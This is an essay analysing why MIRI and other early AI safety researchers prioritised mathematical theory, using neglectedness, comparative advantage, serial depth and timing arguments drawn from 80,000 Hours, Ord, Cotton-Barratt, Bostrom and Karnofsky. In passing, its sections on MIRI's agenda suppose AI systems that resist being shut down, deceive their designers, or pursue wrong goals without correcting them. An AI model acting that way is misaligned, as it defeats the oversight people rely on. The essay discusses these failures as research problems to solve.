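# Why early AI safety researchers put theory first: the argument from neglect and comparative advantage

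## What neglectedness and comparative advantage mean for choosing research

AI safety is research that tries to keep artificial intelligence, above all AI more capable than its makers, from doing serious harm. The field was tiny for most of the 2010s. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) quotes an estimate of fewer than 100 people worldwide in 2017, from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers. Some of the field's most prominent researchers worked on mathematics. They asked how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved, or what an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. Over the same years, deep learning took over most of the rest of AI, but these mathematically minded researchers did little work on it. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layers of simple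 numerical units, by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the network's outputs fit its examples.

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the main home of the theoretical work, remarked that everyone was asking why its research could matter when Google was obviously going to build smarter-than-human AI out of neural networks. MIRI replied that it was developing basic conceptual tools, comparable to probability theory, that should help whatever the AI's design. Another defence was that thousands of machine learning researchers would make real systems dependable because they needed the systems to work, so the few people who worried about the long run should take the theoretical problems that nobody else would work on. A researcher can sincerely believe this argument without having chosen theory because of it.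 Someone who already pictured advanced AI as a mathematical ideal would probably have done the same theory anyway.

### The people and the terms

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its theoretical programme, agent foundations, dealt with idealised reasoning and decision-making, and MIRI also called the core of it highly reliable agent design. Much of this work was based on a picture of advanced AI as a utility maximizer, an agent with a fixed goal that gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and picks the action with the highest expected value. Researchers who hold that picture will ask which goal the agent should have, how it should draw inferences and what rule it should use to choose, and they can study these questions without training a neural network.

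Robustness belongs on the practical side of the division. A robust system keeps behaving as its designers intended on unusual or deliberately hostile inputs. The best-known way to show that a system lacks robustness is with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause a mistake. For example, a network that labels a photograph correctly may give it an entirely different label after someone changes its pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

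Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest funder of AI safety from about 2016. It gave MIRI a grant in 2016 but stated strong reservations about the research. The head of its technical AI safety work recalled this the next year in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*.

### One over the size of the field

Open Philanthropy also created the framework that made neglectedness a standard term among people who compare good causes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version, which the organisation developed with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. The quantity of interest is the good that one more person does by joining a problem. Nobody can measure that directly, so the framework splits it into three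 ratios:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the quantity on the left. Importance, or scale, is the good that a solution would do. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the last ratio. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), then at Oxford, pointed out in a talk that it equals one over the total work already under way. One recruit enlarges a field of N people by a fraction 1/N, which is 10% for a field of 10 and 0.1% for a field of 1,000. If the two fields match on importance and tractability, the recruit to the smaller one does a hundred times as much good.

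That factor of a hundred assumes a particular form of diminishing returns, in which progress grows with the logarithm of effort and each doubling of a field solves the same additional share of the problem. Doubling a field of 10 takes 10 more people, while doubling a field of 1,000 takes 1,000 more for the same progress, so each person added to the smaller field contributes a hundred times as much on average. If returns diminish more slowly, the smaller field's advantage shrinks, and it disappears if they don't diminish at all.

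Cotton-Barratt's essay on the returns to research gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. It models a field as a set of separate problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to the value of solving them. Researchers solve the easy ones first. The field has about as many problems that take 10 to 100 days as problems that take 100 to 1,000, so each tenfold increase in total effort produces about the same benefit. The pattern roughly holds even when researchers choose problems badly. Cotton-Barratt tested this with a toy field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers spread their effort evenly over everything still unsolved. Between 200 and 1,000 units of effort, the value of an extra unit fell to about a quarter of what it had been, compared with a fifth under strictly logarithmic returns.

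Cotton-Barratt also warned that the approximation can break down when a field is just beginning, as AI safety was. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* says that returns may even increase while fewer than 100 people work on an issue. A lone theorist, for example, has nobody to check a proof or argue over a definition, so the tenth theorist may add more than the second did. 80,000 Hours also notes that early work on an untried problem yields information about how solvable it is, which is a reason to go first. Still, "the smaller the field, the better" was a less reliable rule for AI safety in 2014 than for most of the causes people applied it to.

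A field can also be neglected for a good reason. Nobody works on perpetual motion machines because, as Cotton-Barratt observed, the effort would achieve nothing, however valuable success would be. Few institutes study the underlying causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglect as a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons, such as placing little value on the people who would benefit.

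MIRI reported that researchers in industry reacted to its problems in different ways. Some called the questions very important but said they weren't working on them. Some said that the tool MIRI wanted would be awesome but sounded impossible to get. Others asked why MIRI thought anyone needed it. MIRI stressed that, whatever the reaction, nobody in industry was doing the work. That is a fair description of neglect, but the reactions have different implications for the case for theory. Researchers who called a tool impossible doubted that the problem was tractable, while those who asked why anyone needed it doubted that it was important. Only the first reaction, that the questions were important but the researchers had no time for them, is clear evidence of a missed opportunity. MIRI added that it saw little pattern in which problem drew which reaction, so outside opinion offered no easy way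 to identify the most promising problems.

The count of people working on a problem depends on how broadly the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours concedes that narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, and that a motivated person can improve a problem's score by redefining it. In 2015, only a handful of researchers worked full-time on a formal theory of how a machine should reason about its own successors, but whole departments worked on the logic, probability and decision theory that such a theory draws on. Indirect effort, meaning work that people do for other reasons but that also helps, makes the count even harder to pin down.

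Neglectedness helps show where the next researcher should work, but it doesn't rank problems by how much they matter overall. Cotton-Barratt described two gold deposits, one small and easy to dig, the other large and harder to dig. The first digger should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one, so which deposit has "priority" depends on whether we are placing the next person or everybody. Similarly, a safety researcher could think that robustness deserved far more people than theory in total, and still choose to work on theory.

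### Who should do what

A group of workers has a comparative advantage in the task for which it gives up the least other output, even if another group is better at everything. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* illustrates this with apples and oranges. One grower may produce both fruits faster, but a slower grower will still give up either fewer oranges per apple or fewer apples per orange than the faster one.

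Take two researchers, with invented numbers for what each can produce in a year.

| | Theory | or robustness | Cost of one unit of theory | Cost of one unit of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 4 | 3 | 0.75 robustness | 1.33 theory |
| Academic | 1 | 2 | 2 robustness | 0.5 theory |

The safety researcher is better at both tasks, but gives up 1.33 units of theory for each unit of robustness, while the academic gives up only half a unit. Suppose each splits the year evenly between the two. Together they produce 2.5 units of theory and 2.5 of robustness. If the academic instead spends the whole year on robustness, that yields 2 units. The safety researcher can produce the remaining half unit in two months and spend the other ten on theory. Robustness stays at 2.5 units and theory rises to 3.33, a third more from the same amount of work.

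Comparative advantage matters only under certain conditions, which 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018) illustrates with two imaginary colleagues. Carlie would produce 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 or 4. If outreach has room for both, both should do it, for a total of 11, and comparative advantage doesn't affect the choice. It matters when returns diminish or when the roles depend on each other. If each role has room for only one person, Dave should do the research, even though Carlie is better at it and he would have more impact in outreach, because the total is then 8 rather than 6.

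This assumes that Dave will adjust his choice to Carlie's. If he is going into outreach regardless, a second person there adds nothing, and Carlie should do research and produce her 2 units. In international trade, prices lead countries to adjust. When Britain has the comparative advantage in cloth, it profits by selling cloth to Portugal and buying wine. 80,000 Hours points out that people trying to do good have no such mechanism.

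Safety researchers had no agreement with university laboratories to trade theorems for work on robustness, and no market in which a shortage of robustness work would raise its price and attract academics. Academics chose their topics by curiosity, by what journals and conferences would publish, and by what they could get grants for. The division-of-labour argument therefore can't rely on the textbook gain from exchange and has to rely on a forecast of what academics will do unasked. The safety researcher can leave robustness to academics if they are going to work on it anyway. Otherwise, the safety researcher's low opportunity cost of doing theory does nothing to fill the gap.

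This is a question of replaceability, or how likely others would be to do the same work if you did not. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) uses the common example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Somebody else would probably have filled the post, so the surgeon's real contribution is smaller than 100 lives. For the safety researcher in the table, let p be the share of a year's robustness work that academics would have done anyway. A year on robustness then adds 3 × (1 − p) units. If p is 0, theory is the better choice only if a unit of it is worth more than three quarters of a unit of robustness. If p is 0.9, the year on robustness adds only 0.3 units, and theory is better if a unit of it is worth more than about a thirteenth of a unit of robustness. A confident enough forecast that academics will do the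 robustness work can therefore be almost enough reason to choose theory, even for a researcher with no special talent for it.

That is a reason to be careful with the forecast. 80,000 Hours wrote its post partly to apologize for presenting replaceability too simply in its early days. The argument establishes that your true impact is smaller than it looks, but not by how much. If you don't take a job, the employer may find nobody else, or only somebody worse. If you do take it, the person you displace does something useful elsewhere. The corresponding worry in research is that academics would do the robustness work too late, or would settle on a version of the problem that made for good papers but left out the dangerous cases.

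### Few now, nobody later, and us

People who call a problem neglected often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that few people work on it now, that nobody will work on it later, and that they themselves are best placed to work on it.

A headcount can show that few people work on a problem today, but very little else. In January 2020, almost nobody was working on a COVID-19 vaccine, so by the framework's last factor it was among the world's most neglected problems. A few months later, governments and drug companies put billions into it.

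Predicting whether a problem will stay neglected requires looking at incentives. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people trying to do good have any reason to solve it, and whether it falls between two disciplines, since academia tends to overlook such problems. By these tests, robustness looked safe to leave to others. A company that sells driver-assistance software has a commercial reason to care whether a sticker on a road sign fools it, whereas there was no market for research on idealised agents. Timing also matters. Cotton-Barratt extended comparative advantage across time, arguing that only people alive now can meet the challenges that arrive soon, while later challenges can be left to later and perhaps more numerous researchers. "Nobody will do it" may therefore mean "nobody will do it soon enough", which depends on when advanced AI arrives and how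 long theory takes.

A neglected problem can still be the wrong one for a particular group, as a rare parasitic disease would be for a team of logicians. Evidence about comparative advantage is the hardest to get because, as 80,000 Hours points out, you need to know how well other people would do at each of the options. The answer also depends on whom you compare yourself to. In 2018, 80,000 Hours had the impression that mathematics and philosophy were fairly common skills among effective altruists, the movement from which AI safety drew many of its people. A safety group full of logicians might well have had an edge in theory over a typical machine learning laboratory, but it's much less obvious that it had one over the world's mathematics departments. The 4 and 1 in the table are invented, so they can't settle the question. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best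 at* warns that the concept misleads people more often than it helps them.

MIRI's 2015 answer to donors who asked "Why MIRI?" shows how easily claims about present neglect, future neglect and comparative advantage merge. MIRI described its subject as theoretical research "that almost nobody else is pursuing". It argued that academia follows curiosity and tractability while industry follows profit, so neither would obviously arrive at its problems. MIRI had already used this forecast as one of its filters for choosing problems. It also called itself "well-positioned" because its researchers could work full-time without teaching or chasing grants. The claim about present neglect had the best support, since MIRI talked regularly with people in the field. MIRI was more guarded about the future than its admirers sometimes were. It expected solutions to come from itself and its collaborators "at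 least in the near term", and said it would welcome competition. Its case for its own fitness rested mostly on freedom to concentrate, a real asset that would have helped a robustness team just as much.

### Problems that add and problems that multiply

The three-factor formula scores each problem separately, but progress on one problem sometimes changes the value of progress on another. Two problems are substitutes if solving either is enough, as with two rival methods of checking an AI system's work. They are complements if researchers must solve both. For example, choosing the right goal for a system achieves little if a strange input can make the system stop pursuing it, and making the system robust to such inputs doesn't make it safer if its goal is wrong.

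The same invented researchers show how much turns on this. For substitutes, add the total theory and the total robustness; for complements, multiply them.

| Safety researcher's year | Academic produces 2 units of robustness | Academic produces nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, all theory | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Substitutes, half and half | 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| Complements, all theory | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
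| Complements, half and half | 2 × 3.5 = 7 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |

If theory and robustness are substitutes, a year of pure theory beats an even split whether or not the academic delivers the robustness work, so a wrong forecast about academia doesn't change the best choice. If they are complements, pure theory is better than an even split when the academic delivers and worthless otherwise. What academia does therefore matters far more to someone who thinks safe AI needs both theory and robustness than to someone who thinks either might suffice.

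*When causes multiply* (2018), a post on a forum for effective altruists, gives a general rule for dividing resources between complementary inputs. Each input should get resources in proportion to its output elasticity, the percentage by which the result improves when that input grows by 1%. An input with an elasticity of 1 should therefore get ten times the resources of one with an elasticity of 0.1. But the rule applies to everybody's resources combined, and the post concedes that a small group can hardly change the ratio between two very large totals. Such a group usually does best by putting everything into whichever input falls furthest short of its share. By this reasoning, every safety researcher should have worked on theory if thousands of academics were already working on robustness, but safety researchers should have covered both theory and robustness if those thousands were working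 on making networks more accurate and hardly any on making them robust.

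## Before 2014: the case for starting theory early

The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had a budget of $541,080 in 2009 and lost $118,803 to theft that year. Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, cited both figures in his critique *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The field was still poor a few years later. Even after Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

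The Singularity Institute hoped to build Friendly AI, a machine far more intelligent than people, with goals that would be good for them, or to supply the theory to whoever did. Its staff spent much of their time on other things. According to notes from February 2011 held by Open Philanthropy (2011), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and chief theorist, was turning his online essays on rationality into two books. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were looking for academic outlets for the institute's ideas, partly to raise its prestige, while Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk were working on conference papers. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes a networking centre for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, with an annual conference that drew about 1,000 people. Karnofsky complained that the institute seemed to spend most of its time on activities other than developing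 AI or theory.

MIRI made theory its main business only in 2013. It had spent most of its history on strategy research, community-building and rationality training, but other groups now did those things. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, explained the change that October at a meeting with Karnofsky and two outside researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2014). He thought that MIRI had to start making technical progress "since no one else will". He also expected work on the technical problems to teach MIRI things about strategy that it could not learn any other way, and he had found that technical work attracted abler people and more academic interest.

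Neglect was therefore one of several premises in Muehlhauser's argument. He could see that others had taken over the strategy work, but he was predicting that nobody else would do the technical work.

### Work that more people cannot hurry

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, gave MIRI a reason to start on the theory before it had more money and staff, beyond the expectation that nobody else would develop it. He pictured a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI, and thought Friendly AI would most likely lose because of the serial depth of safety research, meaning the number of steps that researchers must take one after another because each depends on the last. Researchers needed a theory of stable self-improvement, so that a machine could rewrite itself repeatedly without its goals drifting, and perhaps also a way to give it the right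 goals to begin with. This looked to Yudkowsky like mathematical work that depended on insight. The builders of unfriendly AI could more easily assemble a system from many pieces made by separate teams at the same time, and they would probably gain more from computing power.

Suppose, for illustration, that safety theory takes 20 steps of a year each, and that each step can begin only when the previous one is complete. Building unfriendly AI takes 2,000 person-years of work, which any number of people can share. With 100 people building it, both projects finish in year 20. In a richer world with twice the staff on both projects, the builders finish in year 10, when the theorists have completed only half their steps. In a poorer world with half the staff on both, the builders finish in year 40, 20 years after the theorists.

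Yudkowsky granted that economic growth also funds safety research, but answered that it funds AI research in general too, which can make better use of the extra people. He would have preferred a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035, but he thought deliberately slowing the world economy would be a poor use of altruists' resources. He agreed with a commenter that growth is only a proxy for technological progress, since a cold war could depress the economy and still speed up military research.

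Yudkowsky mentioned that most of the AI field was pushing towards unfriendly AI, but this argument doesn't depend on neglect, because serial depth would be just as much of a problem if safety had a thousand theorists. The argument even weakens the usual case for joining a small field, since in a strictly serial project an extra researcher may add nothing, and only an earlier start helps. Yudkowsky did give a reason not to leave theory to a later and larger generation, which is that its extra researchers could not make up for the lost years. But he had little evidence for this. He didn't measure how serial safety theory was or how easily AI research could be divided, and relied on his sense that the safety work would be "mathier".

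### Ten people now or a hundred later

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave serial depth less weight in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He compared deep research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. He accepted that this was a reason to begin early, but it was the factor he was least certain of, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. AI seemed much further away than that. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers.

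Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may find that AI was not the greatest risk, that another part of the problem mattered more, that work on regulation would have been better, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. Recruiting people, improving their skills and choosing a direction are less exposed to such mistakes, and an hour spent early on building a movement might yield a hundred hours of labour later. He advised concentrating on these for the next decade and leaving more of the research on particular risks for later decades.

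Ord mentions neglect only in passing in his essay, as a consideration against starting early. MIRI treated its forecast that others would ignore its problems as a reason to begin on them, but Ord thought the difficulty of making such forecasts was a reason to wait, since a researcher in 2035 would know what the mainstream had covered. He made exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is credible, gives the subject academic standing or helps with fundraising. Muehlhauser hoped technical work would attract able people and academic interest, which fits these exceptions better than it fits Yudkowsky's race.

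*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a stronger argument for early research, which Ord acknowledged in a note at the end of his own essay. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, but if it comes soon, few people will have worked on its safety, so each person's contribution will matter more.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives in 10 years, after the field has done 100 person-years of work, and an 80% chance that it arrives in 40 years, after 5,000. With logarithmic returns, the value of an extra person-year in each case is proportional to the probability of that case divided by the total work done in it. A person-year now helps in both cases, so its value is 0.2/100 + 0.8/5,000 = 0.00216. A person-year in year 30 helps only if AI arrives late, so its value is 0.8/5,000 = 0.00016. The early one is worth 13.5 times as much, so ten people working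 this year achieve more than a hundred working in year 30. Even if nearsightedness cuts the value of early work to a tenth, a person-year now is still worth slightly more than one in year 30. But if the chance of early arrival is only 2%, early work is worth about twice as much as late work before that discount and about a fifth as much after it.

Cotton-Barratt's own model compares work aimed at AI that comes within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI that comes 20 to 70 years from now ("later"):

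value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of these medians implies that extra work on the soon scenario is about 3.3 times as valuable. But the estimates varied so much that the product ranges from 0.12, using all the lowest, to 153, using all the highest.

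A second model accounts for work attracting more work, so adding 1% to a field's past effort makes the field 1% larger from then on. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each scenario has already received, not on the field's eventual size. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to AI that comes soon.

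In the first model, work on AI that arrives soon has an advantage because little of it will be done. The model therefore assumes neglect of the early-arrival scenario rather than of a subject, and Cotton-Barratt expected many more people to join the field later. The model also does not particularly favour abstract theory. Cotton-Barratt suggested that preparing for AI that comes soon might mean making assumptions about what kind of AI it will be, so that at least some cases are solved, while a more comprehensive approach might be preferable with more time. Someone who took early arrival seriously therefore had a reason to focus on the most likely design. The serial argument favours theory, but only if theorists have enough years to finish the steps that must be done in sequence.

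### Bostrom's advice on priorities

In the last chapters of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, recommended working first on problems that are urgent as well as important, meaning that people need the solution before machine intelligence takes off. Many of the deepest questions in philosophy and mathematics are not urgent in this sense, because wiser successors could answer them later. Bostrom also valued a discovery by how much sooner it makes the knowledge available, so a mathematician adds little by proving a great theorem shortly before someone else would have.

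Two further criteria were that work should be very likely to do good and that an extra unit of effort should make a large difference. The first was a reason to avoid some technical problems in AI, because solving them might speed up machine intelligence more than it helped anyone control it. A safety researcher could decide not to work on improving AI systems for this reason alone, regardless of who else was doing so.

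Bostrom thought two activities met his criteria best: strategic analysis, which looks for considerations that could change the whole plan, and building a capable community of people and funders. He also supported technical safety research, a more specific measure. Although he doesn't name neglect as a criterion, his argument assumes something close to it, since the value of getting a result sooner and the difference that extra effort makes both depend on what others are doing. His order of priorities is closer to Ord's than to the one MIRI adopted in 2013.

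### Karnofsky's objections and MIRI's replies

Karnofsky doubted that anybody could do useful theory so far in advance. His 2012 critique had three main objections. The first was that a superintelligent machine would be extraordinarily dangerous even if a hundred experts had checked a formal argument that its goal was Friendly. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even then, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

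Second, Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't take anybody there. He expected advanced AI to work like this by default, and thought such a tool could help so much with safety that earlier theory would be unnecessary. Third, he considered the institute's picture of the future far too specific, and gave a probability of over 90% that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

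The second and third objections are partly about timing. In an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, said he would like to see practical safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down when it departs from expected behaviour. Tallinn conceded that nobody knew how long it would be before such tools might be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. He told the 2013 meeting that researchers would do better to tackle the philosophical problems in a laboratory where they could experiment with an AI than through "pure theory".

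Karnofsky argued that the neglect of a cause was not a good enough reason to fund the only organisation working on it. He wrote that donors could set money aside until better organisations appeared. This advice makes sense if little is lost by waiting, which Yudkowsky disputed in his serial argument.

The immediate replies hardly touched on neglect. Muehlhauser said that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. Yudkowsky confined *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) to the second objection. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued that calling a system a tool does not make the mathematics of a safe design much easier. This argument for theory rests on every design needing it, so it would hold however many people were working on the problem.

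Neglect became central at the 2013 meeting. Steinhardt argued that developers had plenty of incentive to work out how an AI should acquire the right goals, even before AI surpassed humans. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years. Steinhardt then remembered researchers whose programs inferred what drivers wanted from how they drove. Yudkowsky was unimpressed, because the programmers had supplied categories such as "slippery road" in advance. He added that he would leave the problem to industry if he saw a gradual commercial path to a solution. His argument therefore did depend on neglect, although Steinhardt had quickly thought of related work.

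Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect ordinary development to fix some failures and leave others. An AI with a false picture of the world makes bad predictions, so it either corrects itself or is discarded. But an AI with the wrong goal can still predict perfectly well, and nothing in its experience will show the mistake. Steinhardt went further and argued that a system that can't cope with a changing world would not work, which implies that developers have to make their systems robust anyway. The division-of-labour argument relies on much the same forecast, but Steinhardt, a critic of MIRI, used it as a reason to worry less.

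Almost all the theoretical problems were neglected, so neglect was little help to MIRI in deciding which to start with. It had begun with the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that reasons in the same way. Steinhardt was much more excited about studying how an AI could learn its goals. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky says that the Löbian obstacle might not matter for real AI at all. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he had no equally precise version of the problem Steinhardt preferred.

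## 2014 to 2015: MIRI's three filters for choosing problems

MIRI needed a way to choose among many neglected problems. On 23 December 2014 it published one in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a technical agenda by two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. Each of the agenda's six topics had a supporting paper. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains that the title changed in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one about machine learning. The new title began with "Agent Foundations", which became the usual name for the whole programme.

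### Six topics and four criteria

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Four of their topics concern reliability, whatever the goals are. One of these, realistic world-models, covers how a machine can learn about a world that contains it. The standard mathematical theory of learning doesn't address this because it puts the learner outside its environment.

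Decision theory deals with what a machine should count as the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A program that uses ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and betrays it, even though the copy will make the same move. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts you already know, because working it out takes too long. Someone can know every part of a complicated machine and still not know where it will drop a ball. Vingean reflection, which includes the Löbian obstacle, is reasoning about a successor too clever to predict in detail.

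The other two topics are corrigibility and value learning. A corrigible agent would let people correct it. For instance, it would shut down when someone pressed a button, but would have no reason to press the button itself or to stop anyone from pressing it. Value learning means using examples to teach an agent what people want. This can go wrong if the examples show happy people and the agent learns to build mechanical dolls that look happy.

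Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that they considered tractable, uncrowded, focused, and unsafe to hand over to earlier AI systems. They counted a problem as tractable if it was concrete enough for immediate progress. Most work on aligning real smarter-than-human systems failed this test, because nobody had a working design for one. Tractability therefore favoured theory even without considering how crowded a problem was, at least if experiments with the AI of 2014 would reveal little about smarter-than-human AI.

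A field counted as uncrowded if it had no abundance of existing research and ordinary AI research might leave its problems unsolved. The agenda's example of a crowded field is program verification, proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Soares and Fallenstein thought it absolutely crucial for extremely reliable programs but left it out, primarily because a lively community was already studying it. By MIRI's own account, then, neglect affected what it worked on. But because program verification is itself mathematical, the example shows MIRI leaving one kind of theory to others. It is much weaker evidence that neglect kept MIRI away from practical work.

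A focused tool would help people design aligned systems in particular, not just intelligent systems in general. Soares and Fallenstein worried that powerful AI might arrive before the tools for using it safely.

The criterion about handing problems over to AI systems comes from the expectation that they will eventually do much of AI research. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own sight was poor, and most goals would give it a reason to do so. But if an AI has incentives to deceive people, they can't safely ask it to design one without those incentives.

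Towards the end of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein compared their topics with the criteria. On crowding, they wrote only that the problems were "certainly not very crowded", and gave no count of researchers or papers. Some of the subjects had long histories. Their own references trace decision theory back to Pascal, and work on assigning probabilities to logical sentences to at least 1955. They considered narrower questions neglected, such as how a deterministic program should reason about the actions it won't take, which they thought no existing method answered satisfactorily.

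They were less confident about focus. Some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that progress on them might make any intelligent system easier to design, but expected a marked benefit for aligned systems in particular. That possibility also weakens the case for neglect, because ordinary AI researchers have more reason to develop a tool if it helps AI in general.

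Soares and Fallenstein answered that ordinary researchers might stop too early. The usual causal reasoning fails in the game against a copy, but it may be good enough for building a machine smarter than people. Developers could get such a machine working with rules of thumb that nobody fully understood, and would then have little reason to look for the theory underneath. They treated this as a risk rather than a certainty, noting that theory had often come before application in the past, but had often come after it too. They wanted to make sure that theory came first where mistakes could be catastrophic.

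### Muehlhauser's shorter list

Luke Muehlhauser reduced the criteria to three in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a guest post published on 18 March 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's page carries Soares's name but introduces the post as Muehlhauser's. He wrote that MIRI specialised in questions that people could not delegate to future human-level AI, that were tractable today, and that were uncrowded.

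Muehlhauser put delegation first. A human-level AI would have the ability and the incentive to improve its own machine vision, but if its preferences were wrong, it might never have an incentive to fix them. Yudkowsky had made much the same point at the 2013 meeting.

Muehlhauser was blunter about tractability than the agenda was. He wrote that the research had to be theoretical and exploratory because there were no concrete designs for human-level AI to test. It should still be technical wherever possible, he said, so that researchers could show clear progress, for example by finding a formal solution to a problem that nobody could yet solve even with unlimited computing power.

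He offered two precedents. The computer scientist Butler Lampson built simple models of covert channels two decades before anyone observed them in practice. These channels let programs leak information through parts of a computer not intended for communication. Researchers also worked on quantum algorithms long before anyone had a large-scale quantum computer. Both precedents are encouraging, but in each case the theorists knew a good deal about the machine they were studying. Quantum mechanics specifies what a quantum computer can do, but MIRI had no comparable description of human-level AI.

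Muehlhauser's example of a crowded area was formal verification for near-future AI systems, which already received significant funding. The problems MIRI worked on got limited attention elsewhere. He compared only current levels of effort and did not forecast what other researchers would do later.

### A question before the filters

*MIRI's Approach* (2015) gives the fullest account of the filters. Soares posted it on the forum LessWrong under the username So8res on 30 July, during MIRI's summer fundraiser. He had become MIRI's executive director the month before.

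MIRI had narrowed its subject before it applied any filter. Soares explained that MIRI studied AI that would be written as new software rather than copied from human brains, and that it did almost nothing but technical research. It selected researchers for their skill in mathematics and computer science, not in forecasting or politics.

MIRI's reason for specialising in technical research was closer to comparative advantage than to neglect, although it had partly created that advantage through its choice of staff. In *I am Nate Soares, AMA*, a question session held in June on a forum for effective altruists, somebody asked Soares which parts of reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) were the most neglected. He named policy work and international coordination. He said that working out how to build an aligned AI was only part of the problem, and that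 making sure people actually built it would be much harder during an arms race. If neglect had been the only consideration, MIRI would have worked on policy and coordination instead.

Within technical research, MIRI looked for problems by first asking what it would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler". For example, it might look for alignment problems that would remain even with enormous computing power and a very simple goal. It then applied the filters and kept the problems that were tractable, uncrowded and critical. A problem was critical if people could not safely delegate it to a machine without first solving it themselves.

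The wording of the criteria changed over these seven months:

| | Soares and Fallenstein's agenda | Muehlhauser, March 2015 | Soares, July 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Concrete and open to immediate progress | Open to theoretical, exploratory work today | Open to productive mathematical research today |
| Uncrowded | Little research now, and ordinary AI research may not solve it | Little attention now | Ordinary capabilities research is unlikely to address it |
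| Not for delegation | Unsafe to leave to earlier AI systems | Impossible to leave to human-level AI | Unsafe to leave to a machine before people solve it |
| Focused | Useful for aligned systems in particular | Not listed | Not listed |

The changes to the "uncrowded" filter affect how much the division-of-labour argument has to prove. A problem that ordinary researchers had a 60% chance of solving would pass the agenda's test, since they "may not" solve it, but it would fail Soares's July test. Soares's version relies entirely on a forecast, and his essay gave no evidence for it. He evidently thought none was needed, since he described all three filters as usually uncontroversial.

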